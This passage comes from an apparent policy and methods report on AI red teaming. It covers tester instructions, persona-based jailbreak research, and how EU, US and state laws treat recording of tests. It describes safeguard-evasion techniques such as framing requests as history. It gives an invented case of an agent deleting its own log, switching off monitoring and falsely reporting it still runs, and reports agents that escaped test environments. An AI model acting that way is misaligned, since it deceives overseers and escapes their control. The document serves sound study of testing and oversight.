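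Dropping definitions from human testers' instructions on this evidence would be a mistake. Definitions help people agree on what counts as a finding, and the experiment involved no human testers. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies of people and hope their work will prompt such studies. An organizer using a testing agent could try giving the examples to the agent and the definitions only to the judge.

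Public competitions would be a cheap way to test how people respond to different instructions. An organizer with several hundred entrants could randomly assign half of them instructions that define harm and the other half instructions that don't, then count the distinct faults each group found. Communication between entrants would make any difference between the groups harder to detect, but would be unlikely to reverse it.

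### Giving every tester a different assignment

Google DeepMind tried to steer testers with a program that generates their instructions. The program fills a template with random values, so that each conversation has its own assignment (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*). The assignment names a rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push (low, medium or high) and a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. The tester chooses a topic and commits to it before starting. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also names a group to target by race, gender or both. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model under these instructions.

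The assignments still left testers room to improvise. The researchers encouraged 10 to 15 turns but let testers decide when to stop, and conversations averaged about 16. Afterwards, testers noted whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other, so the record also included unplanned findings. The instruction to push gently partly addresses the practitioner's complaint to Singh and colleagues that nobody knows how to test for normal users.

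Weidinger and colleagues wanted the assignments to spread testers more evenly over the harms they were studying. To check, they compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and from DEF CON, using software that mapped similar conversations close together and sorted them into 20 groups. They judged from the map that STAR's conversations covered their target area well and were less clustered than the other two sets.

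By STAR's own counts, its conversations were more concentrated in a few groups than Anthropic's or DEF CON's. Its three largest groups, on gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, held 56 percent of its conversations, compared with 52 percent for the three largest in Anthropic's data and 43 percent in DEF CON's. The comparison is a little unfair to STAR, because its assignments deliberately sent testers to those subjects and may have varied the conversations within each group. The counts do show that testers worked on the subjects they were assigned.

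This is useful only if the instructions cover the right areas. The researchers also mapped conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30 percent of these involved advice and recommendations, compared with about 1 percent in STAR, and 13 percent involved software or images, compared with none in STAR. STAR was designed to find social harms, so its results didn't need to match users' complaints, but a company that tested only with these assignments would miss many of the problems its users notice.

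The three exercises used different people and models, so comparing them can't show whether the assignments made attacks more successful or more varied than free exploration would have. STAR did, however, randomly assign which group each tester had to target, so comparisons between groups are much fairer than in an exercise where testers choose their own targets.

Unlike the KAIST study, STAR also used independent judges from the group under attack. Normally, two judges rated each conversation about their own group on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, so later readers can see which findings were contested. They also had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half, which let them test whether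 personal experience helps people find faults.

### Testing in character

A persona, or description of an imagined person, is a looser kind of instruction than an assignment. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites prompts by combining kinds of risk with styles of attack. They drew up to 150 starting prompts from HarmBench and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well out of date. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers.

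Some personas were experts at manipulation and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote two of each by hand, then had a model generate new ones to suit each prompt.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
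| Experts invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist was best at getting past safeguards, mainly by setting requests in the past. Fixing that one weakness might stop many of these attacks. The invented experts were slightly less successful but produced more varied attacks, so they seem the better choice for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

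Diversity here means only how little the prompts' wording overlaps. Two prompts can request the same thing in different words and score as diverse, so a high score doesn't show that the attacks covered more harms. Success rate is also a poor way to choose between an expert and a yoga instructor. If a model gives dangerous answers to someone who seems to be an ordinary user, its developer should want to know, even if the expert succeeds twice as often.

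Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks succeed, while details such as age and family make the attacks more varied. This is only a hunch, because there are just four handwritten personas and they differ in many ways, and the researchers call their answer preliminary. They also say that the generated personas can be stereotypical. One tester thought most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn how a model treats members of that group.

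That tester was one of 11 industry practitioners who tried an interactive version. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten minutes using a menu of risks and attack styles, and half an hour writing personas and editing the prompts the software produced from them. All of them said they were surprised by attacks based on their own personas. Several used the software's suggestions to stop repeating the same ideas, without following the suggestions exactly. Using instructions this way is promising because testers tend to keep reusing a prompt that succeeds.

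Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, and participants were more reluctant to push for harmful content when writing in the first person. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Asking testers to describe a fictional attacker might therefore be easier on them and produce bolder attacks, but those attacks might also be less realistic. For example, another practitioner wrote about a spy who had lived in Germany and Russia, who is unlike most customers of a pharmacy chain.

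Practitioners who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote more personas than anyone else, made three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues conclude that working on a prompt is more effective than inventing another persona. But everyone had about the same amount of time, so writing personas left less time for editing, and each edit gave the tester another chance to succeed. The correlations may therefore mostly reflect how many tries each person made.

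The study also can't show that personas work better than writing by hand or choosing from a menu. All participants used the three methods in the same order, so they had 20 minutes of practice, and perhaps some fatigue, before they used personas. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of practice, the study would have needed half the participants to start with personas.

### Scripts and free exploration in ordinary software

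Software researchers have run an experiment that AI red teaming lacks, comparing people who write their tests beforehand with people who make them up as they go. A test written beforehand, called a script or test case, lists the inputs, the steps and the expected result. In exploratory testing, people design each test while running earlier ones and learning how the program behaves.

In *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2013), Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated an experiment they had run with a colleague in 2007. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues ran their own version in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014). All three experiments used jEdit, a text editor into which the researchers had inserted extra faults. Every student in the two earlier experiments tried both approaches, on different features, while Afzal and colleagues gave each person only one.

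| | 2007 | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Time spent exploring | 90 minutes | 4.6 hours on average, no limit | 90 minutes |
| Time spent on scripts | About 7 hours writing, 90 minutes testing | 14.1 hours writing, 5.4 hours testing | 90 minutes for both |
| Faults per person, exploring | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
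| Faults per person, with scripts | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| False reports per person | Twice as many with scripts | 1.84 exploring, 2.90 with scripts | 0.77 exploring, 1.26 with scripts |

The two earlier experiments found no statistically significant difference in the number of faults, while Afzal and colleagues found more than four times as many through exploration as with scripts (292 against 64). The main reason for the different results is almost certainly the time needed to write scripts. Students in the earlier experiments arrived with scripts they had spent many hours writing. People in the later one had to write theirs during the 90-minute test session, which left much less time to use the program. The result is a good argument against writing detailed scripts when there is only an afternoon for the whole job, but it doesn't show that people find fewer faults when they already have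 a good script.

Scripts can take a lot of time to write. If that time counts, Itkonen and Mäntylä's students found 0.33 faults an hour with scripts and 1.49 by exploring. If only testing time counts, the rates are 1.32 and 1.49, and the difference isn't significant. A company that will run the same script after every update can spread the writing time over many tests, so the second comparison may be more relevant to it.

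Exploratory testing did slightly better in 2007, when testing time was short, and scripted testing did slightly better when students could take as long as they liked. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that time pressure harms scripted testing more than exploratory testing. Neither difference was significant, so the reversal could be due to chance, but it fits the much larger gap that Afzal and colleagues found under tighter time limits.

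In the untimed experiment, students who spent longer running their scripts tended to find more faults (a correlation of 0.45), but among explorers, time and faults were almost unrelated (0.03). Explorers may have run out of ideas after the easy discoveries, or the better explorers may have finished sooner. Some said they felt lost and didn't know where to test next. Others found that keeping a log interrupted their work, which is a problem for anyone who wants a record of improvised testing.

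The experiments also had conflicting results about which faults people found. Afzal and colleagues rated 45 percent of the explorers' faults as severe or critical, compared with 26 percent of those found with scripts. Explorers found 30 faults that appeared only under three or more conditions at once, while people with scripts found two. Itkonen and Mäntylä saw almost no difference in severity or difficulty. Scripts written in a hurry probably covered only simple cases, whereas students with 14 hours to write could include more complicated ones.

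False reports included duplicates, reports nobody could understand, and faults the researchers couldn't reproduce. Scripts led to significantly more of these in both earlier experiments. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following a script report every mismatch with the expected result without asking whether several mismatches have the same cause. The later experiment found no significant difference, and its totals of 27 false reports from explorers and 44 from script users don't match its own breakdown by students and practitioners, which gives 44 for each approach.

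DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a commentary on the 2007 experiment, says the study has "some pretty serious problems" and objects that people often treat exploratory testing as a technique. This matters because all three experiments taught or told both groups to use the same techniques, such as trying values at the edge of what a program accepts. Explorers in the later two also had a one-page brief listing features to cover and problems to look for. The experiments therefore compared writing detailed tests in advance with working from a brief, and did not measure how testers perform without a plan.

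### From a text editor to a chatbot

The time needed to write a script carries over most easily to AI red teaming, because it depends more on the tester than on the system. If a red team has one day with a new model, writing detailed scripts will take up much of it. The tendency to report one fault several times may also carry over, since a tester working down a list of banned keywords has little reason to ask whether ten bad answers have a common cause.

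Practitioners found somewhat more faults than students with either approach, but Afzal and colleagues couldn't rule out chance. This lack of a clear difference probably doesn't carry over to AI red teaming. The participants were testing a text editor, so they all knew how it should behave, and they had the manual. A student who explores a medical chatbot can read a dangerous dose without noticing anything wrong, and no manual gives the correct answer to every question.

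A text editor also doesn't resist testing, and its faults don't change during it. Its testers were checking whether features worked, which is closer to ordinary quality control than to an attack. A chatbot's refusals give testers more reason to adapt, which would favor exploration, but the jEdit experiments can't show by how much.

The biggest difference is that an AI system can answer the same prompt differently each time. A script that sends every prompt once will usually miss a fault that appears one time in 20. A tester who is exploring may see the fault once and never get it again. If a judge then tries the same prompt ten times, there is about a 60 percent chance that the fault won't reappear (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and under the rule in the jEdit experiments, the judge would call it a false report. A red team that copied this rule would throw out real findings. Red teams should instead keep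 the original conversation as evidence and use repeat attempts to estimate how often the fault occurs.

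## What laws and standards require testers to record

Employers mostly decide whether their red teams record failed attempts and changes of plan. A few laws now require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess them and report the results, but they cover the results in much more detail than the testing that produced them.

In an invented example, a tester finds a serious fault in an AI agent by abandoning the plan she was given. The developer gives her 40 prepared requests to find out whether the agent will help with cyberattacks. The agent refuses the first 12. She then notices that it has deleted a line from the log of its own actions, so she drops the other 28 requests and tries to make it interfere with its monitoring again. Her first 15 attempts fail, but in three later ones the agent switches off its monitoring software and claims that the software is still running.

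### Two duties in one sentence

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct requirement. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which roughly means the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art," which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing," according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The European Commission expects these duties to affect only a small number of companies. A pharmacy chain that puts a supplier's chatbot on its website, for example, would not have them.

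The duty to follow a standardized protocol is hard to reconcile with the duty to test adversarially. A standardized protocol sets the tasks and scoring in advance so that someone else can repeat the evaluation, whereas a good adversarial tester reacts to what the system does. On a strict reading, adversarial testing is part of the evaluation and must also follow a standardized protocol, so the tester should have finished her 40 requests and investigated the missing log line later. On a looser reading, the protocol can fix the access, hours and scoring, and let her decide what to investigate.

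The looser reading seems better. Article 55 also calls for methods that reflect the state of the art, and since the work of Nasr and colleagues, those methods have to include adaptive attacks. But the Act doesn't define "standardised" or "documenting," so a provider could argue that a short account of the three successes is enough.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides much of the detail on how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. Following the Code gives signatories a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof.

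The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Signatories should therefore allow testers to depart from the written protocol, although the Code doesn't set a minimum amount of open-ended testing.

Its rules on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, also discourage superficial testing. Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and use the tools and settings that real users will have. A team that sent 40 simple requests and stopped would struggle to show that it had met this standard. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies report about elicitation with these rules. It includes details such as flexible computing limits and results over five tries, which help readers judge how hard a company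 pushed its model but not whether a tester changed approach during testing.

The Code is unusually specific about resources. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than most of the exercises that outsiders have studied. Testing teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, and the suggested qualifications include a PhD or three years of relevant experience. Those qualifications make sense for biological weapons, but they would be a poor way to choose testers for the faults that GNAReddy or the KAIST participants could recognize. Most of those faults, however, fall outside the systemic risks that the Code covers.

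Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can also go ahead without an evaluator, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer for money or management, and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The outsourcing firm whose boss wanted the blue team to win would have trouble meeting this definition.

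Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation. To explain the invented case honestly, the developer would have to mention that 28 requests never ran. The results should also include the failures, though not necessarily a transcript of each one.

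The AI Office gets some transcripts, because the report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. In the invented case, 27 of the 30 conversations were failures, so most of a random five would probably be failures too. Five samples can also reveal a common problem in a much larger test. If the problem affects 30 percent of attempts, as model B4's refusals did in AISI's tests, five samples will include at least one example about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). They are much less useful for finding rare behavior. If something appears in 1 percent of transcripts, five samples will include no examples of it about 95 percent of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more.

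The tester's reason for changing the plan is the detail most likely to go unrecorded. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including "results and strategies," for at least ten years after release, and must also track "key decisions" in their risk assessment. A lawyer could argue that one tester's decision to change the plan isn't a key decision, even if it led to the most important finding in the report.

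Under the Code, each developer has a framework, a company-wide document that explains how it manages systemic risks. The developer's regular reviews must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Extending this rule to individual test plans would cover testers who depart from those plans, though it would produce a lot of paperwork if it applied to every reworded prompt.

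The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The public may get a summary with sensitive material removed, but only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outside evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings, so readers may learn more from them than from the developer.

### Enforcement and the research exemption

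Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since August 10, on how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and protects confidential information. Regulators can therefore test a model themselves and use the results to check the developer's records.

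The first effort to enforce the EU's AI rules concerns tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and hacked other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and formally requested more information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

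By December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

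The companies' best defense may be that the EU AI Act doesn't apply. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that Article 2(6) exempts models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) quotes a scholar who calls the Act "largely not applicable to research activities," but argues that the exemptions leave researchers unsure of their duties and that publishing a model may end the protection. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

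A literal reading of the exemption for testing would make much of Article 55 pointless, because developers do much of their red teaming before release. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duty as beginning when a provider puts a model on the market, and as requiring the provider to account for its earlier tests then. On this reading, the developer in the invented case would have to account to the AI Office for the tester's session once it released the agent. If it cancelled the release because of her discovery but kept using the agent in its own office, it might not have to report anything. That would be a bad result, since the agent could still switch off its monitoring there.

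Regulators have some counterarguments. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although legal experts doubt that the Act reaches this far. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and both companies' agents ended up on strangers' servers, although neither company had planned to test them there.

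### Federal guidance in the United States

American federal policy has depended more on executive orders and voluntary guidance. President Biden's order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." Its list of flaws included unforeseen behavior, so the tester's discovery would have fit the definition even though it wasn't in her plan. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

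NIST's Generative AI Profile, which the CAMLIS testers used in 2024, is still available as voluntary guidance. It recommends red teaming and notes that the quality of results depends on the testers' background and expertise. The broader NIST framework it is based on asks organizations to document risks that they can't or won't measure. A developer that followed this advice could record the 28 unsent requests as a gap, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

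In June 2026, another executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare noted in October that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but concluded that a licensing system had emerged in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it requires developers to hand over test plans or failed attempts, or whether government testers have to record their own.

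Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarizes a bill on independent evaluation and reporting, aimed at developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

An international standard might eventually influence practice in both Europe and North America. In 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a specification on red teaming as part 7 of their ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Such documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, but European standards bodies often adopt ISO texts. The drafters' choices about recording failed attempts could therefore matter more than the specification's voluntary status suggests.

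### California, and two versions of a New York law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares it with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, and say how much it involved outside evaluators. It doesn't have to keep or publish a log of each test.

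New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), went further. As passed in June 2025, it required large developers to record, when reasonably possible, their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure." They also had to keep the records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

This clause never took effect. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's timeline in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has no replication requirement. Much of the new text resembles California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes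 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The lost clause would have helped only partly in the invented case. Someone repeating the tester's procedure would need to know that she left the plan after request 12, but they could reproduce her three successes without knowing about the 15 failures or why a missing log line had caught her attention. The bill also required enough detail for third parties to repeat the test but gave outsiders no right to see the records, which left the developer with the only copy.

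The amended law requires a developer to keep information for five years only if the developer redacts it from documents it publishes. A developer can leave the tester's log out of its public summary altogether, and this rule then doesn't require it to keep the log. The state office that administers the law may consider further reporting requirements.

The amendment also dropped the 2025 text's ban on misleading "omissions". The new text prohibits false or misleading statements but excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A summary implying that all 40 requests had run could still break the rule, but one that left out how many ran probably wouldn't. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

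The two states' rules on internal testing are clearer than the EU's. Both states require large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally. New York will also require them to send a state office summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception counts only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior."

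That exception gives the tester's original plan some legal importance. The plan was about cyberattacks, so the deleted log line may be reportable if the risk was great enough. Her three later successes probably aren't, because by then she was trying to provoke the behavior. Whether the developer must report anything could therefore depend on when she left the plan. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason to write very broad plans or be vague afterwards about a test's purpose.

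### The tester's case under each text

The table gives the most likely reading of each text. Courts and regulators could read some of them differently.

| Text | Must the developer record the change? | The failed attempts? | The reason? | Who may see the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Results, with some transcripts | Only if it was a key decision | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
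| NIST Profile | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Whomever the developer chooses |
| California's SB 53 | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | The public sees a summary of the assessment |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 | Probably, to allow replication | Only if needed for replication | No explicit duty | The developer, with no general right for outsiders |
| RAISE as amended in 2026 | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | The public sees a summary of the assessment |

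The Japan AI Safety Institute's voluntary guide recommends logging every attack input, so it covers failed attempts more fully than any of these laws.

### Comparable results or checklist compliance

The case for standardized protocols is strongest when a regulator wants to compare models. A law that fixed the number of tries and the scoring would stop developers from publishing one-try and 50-try success rates as if they were the same measure. Companies also need to know beforehand what the law requires, and a regulator could fine a developer much more easily for skipping a required test than for having testers who lack curiosity.

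The main objection to a compulsory protocol is that companies will do only what it requires, like the Chinese teams that worked through lists of keywords. The protocol would also lose its value, as any fixed test set does, and probably faster, because every developer would have a reason to train its models to pass it.

Laws that hold a company to its own written promises have a related problem. New York can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its published framework. If that framework promises that testers will complete every planned request, the tester in the invented case put her employer in breach when she found a serious fault and left the list unfinished. The company's lawyers might respond by telling testers to finish the list first, or by making the framework too general to break, and neither would be good for safety.

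Compulsory records could also make managers nervous about exploratory testing, since a regulator or plaintiff might take an interest in any strange answer in a log. Confidential reporting to the AI Office reduces this worry, but it leaves the public with only a summary. The laws are too new for anyone to know whether managers will react this way.

On balance, the law should standardize a small set of tests for comparing models and the conditions of testing, such as access, time and scoring. It should leave testers free to decide how to search for faults, because the evidence for adaptive testing is strong and a regulator can't specify a test for a fault nobody has thought of. The Code of Practice comes closest to this arrangement because it requires both reproducible evaluations and open-ended testing. But a developer can probably comply without recording why the tester stopped at request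 12. The next team would then start with another 40 requests about cyberattacks and no instruction to check the logs.

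## Ways to record work that the protocol does not describe

A tester who departs from her plan could write down when she did so, what prompted her and what she tried next. Three sentences are enough, and an organizer can ask for them even if the law doesn't require it. Several other proposals would help readers see unplanned work. AI developers and evaluators already use some of them, and others come from software testing and medicine.

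| Proposal | What readers could learn | Use in AI testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or describe the instructions | What the organizer asked testers to look for | Some organizers publish the full text |
| Reporting templates | Access, time, methods and conflicts of interest | Researchers have applied them to published reports, though the most detailed one excludes red teaming |
| Short sessions with a written mission and a debrief | How much of the work was unplanned | Borrowed from software testing, though some exercises have used parts of it |
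| Deviation records | What changed, when and why | Borrowed from clinical trials, with similar advice for automated AI tests |
| Full logs and an outside reviewer | What testers sent, including failures | In partial use |
| Legal protection and a channel for reporting pressure | What outsiders can find, and who narrowed or stopped a test | Bounties and contests permit particular tests; broader protection is mostly a proposal |

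### One session and its record

Suppose the pharmacy chain asks a tester to make 12 direct attempts to get an excessive dose from the chatbot, then test combinations of medicines. All 12 attempts fail, but in the last answer the chatbot converts milliliters into spoonfuls unprompted. She skips the combinations and spends the rest of the session asking about household measures. In three of her eight new attempts, the chatbot confuses a teaspoon with a tablespoon, which would roughly triple the dose.

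The chain could report three findings in 20 attempts, or 15 percent, but that rate would not be accurate for either approach. If next month's tester makes 20 direct attempts that all fail, the rate will drop to zero, and the chain may credit its supplier with an improvement that did not happen.

A more useful record would keep the two parts of the session separate:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | 12 direct attempts to get an excessive dose, then combinations of medicines |
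| Planned attempts | 0 findings in 12 |
| Change | Switched to household measures after attempt 12 |
| Reason | The chatbot converted a dose into spoonfuls unprompted |
| Unplanned attempts | 3 findings in 8, probably all the same fault |
| Reason for stopping | End of the session |
| Planned work not done | Combinations of medicines |
| Limits set by a manager or client | None |
| Next step | Retest household measures with new questions |

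The 12 failures are only mildly reassuring. If every direct attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chain could be 95 percent confident only that this chance was below about 22 percent, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. The three successes suggest where to look next. The record also shows that nobody tested combinations of medicines, which a reader could not tell from "3 of 20".

The observed rate of 3 in 8, or 37.5 percent, is not a reliable estimate of risk. The tester chose household measures because she had already seen something odd there, and she probably modeled later questions on those that had worked. Even without these biases, eight attempts are so few that the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 76 percent. If she had decided to stop at the third finding, the raw rate would also be too high on average, because such a run always ends on a finding. The standard correction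 for this gives (3 − 1) / (8 − 1), or about 29 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof," which gives examples of bad behavior without measuring how common it is. The three answers serve that purpose well, and the supplier should fix the fault however often it occurs.

To estimate the error rate, someone else could write 40 new questions about household measures before seeing any answers. If four produced the error, the chain could estimate a rate of 10 percent for questions of this kind. If one customer conversation in 200 includes such a question, about one in 2,000 would contain the error.

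The retest needs new questions because the old ones helped to reveal the fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice for automated tests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends exploring with two to five test items, refining the method on most of the rest, and keeping 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final result. It excludes red teaming, but this advice is easy to apply there.

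### Publishing the instructions

The proposal from Feffer and colleagues would take the least work. They want organizers to publish testers' instructions, or to describe them on the thirteen dimensions when the text itself could help attackers. The pharmacy chain could write in a few minutes that its tester had two topics, two hours, no examples and a pharmacist's definition of injury. The researchers' simulations suggest that the wording of instructions can change the results, but the researchers didn't test whether people interpret a success rate better when they have the instructions.

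A protocol's published text omits what organizers say aloud. At DEF CON in 2024, the CSET researcher understood the real target only after talking to an organizer. A dated list of testers' questions and the organizers' answers would have preserved that conversation for anyone who wanted to repeat the exercise. It would also help during the exercise, since shy testers could read the answers to other people's questions.

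### Reporting templates

Instructions don't show how much time or access the testers had, or who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for this context, with six headings: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any outside review. Integrity includes how a company chose and paid its evaluators. The checklist suits red teaming as well as other kinds of evaluation.

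Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each heading, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The average was 1.25 for what evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could earn full marks for stating, with reasons, that nobody had reviewed the work.

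Filling in a card takes time that small teams may not have. One expert told the researchers that when the work is chaotic, it is often hard to measure the time and other resources an evaluation uses. None of the card's six headings specifically covers changes of plan, so an organizer would have to add a line for them.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give developers a more detailed template in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard with 28 criteria and a three-page form. They developed the standard in consultation with 23 experts, and it covers fixed tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity, but they left out red teaming, which is a different method.

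One STREAM criterion covers departures from a test's standard method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of why these matter. OpenAI had tested o1 and o3 on virology questions that asked for one correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which made the test, later used its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned the difference, but a reader who knew which format OpenAI had used could have asked about it.

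Reed and colleagues, who helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria in their count, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. Companies could therefore improve their reports a lot by copying one another, except in describing how they drew out the model's abilities, which no report did fully.

A year later, in *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the work of filling in forms by having software assemble cards from public sources. They applied it to 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and metric, the sources lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

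Their framework, based on a review of 52 papers, includes adaptations during a test and differences between runs. The software mostly omits these because developers rarely publish them and few people fill in extra forms. Reuel and colleagues would leave decisions made before or during a test to other records, such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before starting. This compromise is sensible for settings that already appear in print, but software can recover the pharmacy tester's reason for switching to spoonfuls only if she writes it down.

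### A mission, a time limit and a conversation

Software testers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when managers wanted to know what people doing unscripted testing had done all day. *Session-Based Test Management* (Bach, 2000) describes one solution, which Bach and his brother developed while leading a team on a large product. Each tester works without interruption for about 90 minutes on a charter, a short statement of what to test or what problems to look for. The tester decides how to carry it out. Afterwards, she fills in a session sheet with notes, faults, questions and a rough breakdown of her time, and discusses it with the test manager.

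The sheet separates time spent on the charter from time spent on "opportunity," meaning work outside the charter. Bach encouraged testers to leave the charter when they came across an important problem, but opportunity testing took up only 1 percent of the team's time over two months. That figure probably leaves out the largest departures, because if a tester spent nearly a whole session off the charter, the manager rewrote the charter to match and the session counted as planned work.

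Rewriting the charter makes sense for tracking progress, but an AI red team would do better to keep the original and add changes below it. If the pharmacy chain changed its charter to "test household measures," readers would think that someone had anticipated the fault, and they would have no reason to ask about combinations of medicines.

The debrief covers what happened, what the tester achieved, what got in the way, what remains to do and how she feels about it. Asking about feelings is useful in red teaming because the work can distress testers. Debriefs take up a lot of the manager's time, but when Bach's team tried dropping them, the session sheets got worse and the statistics became meaningless.

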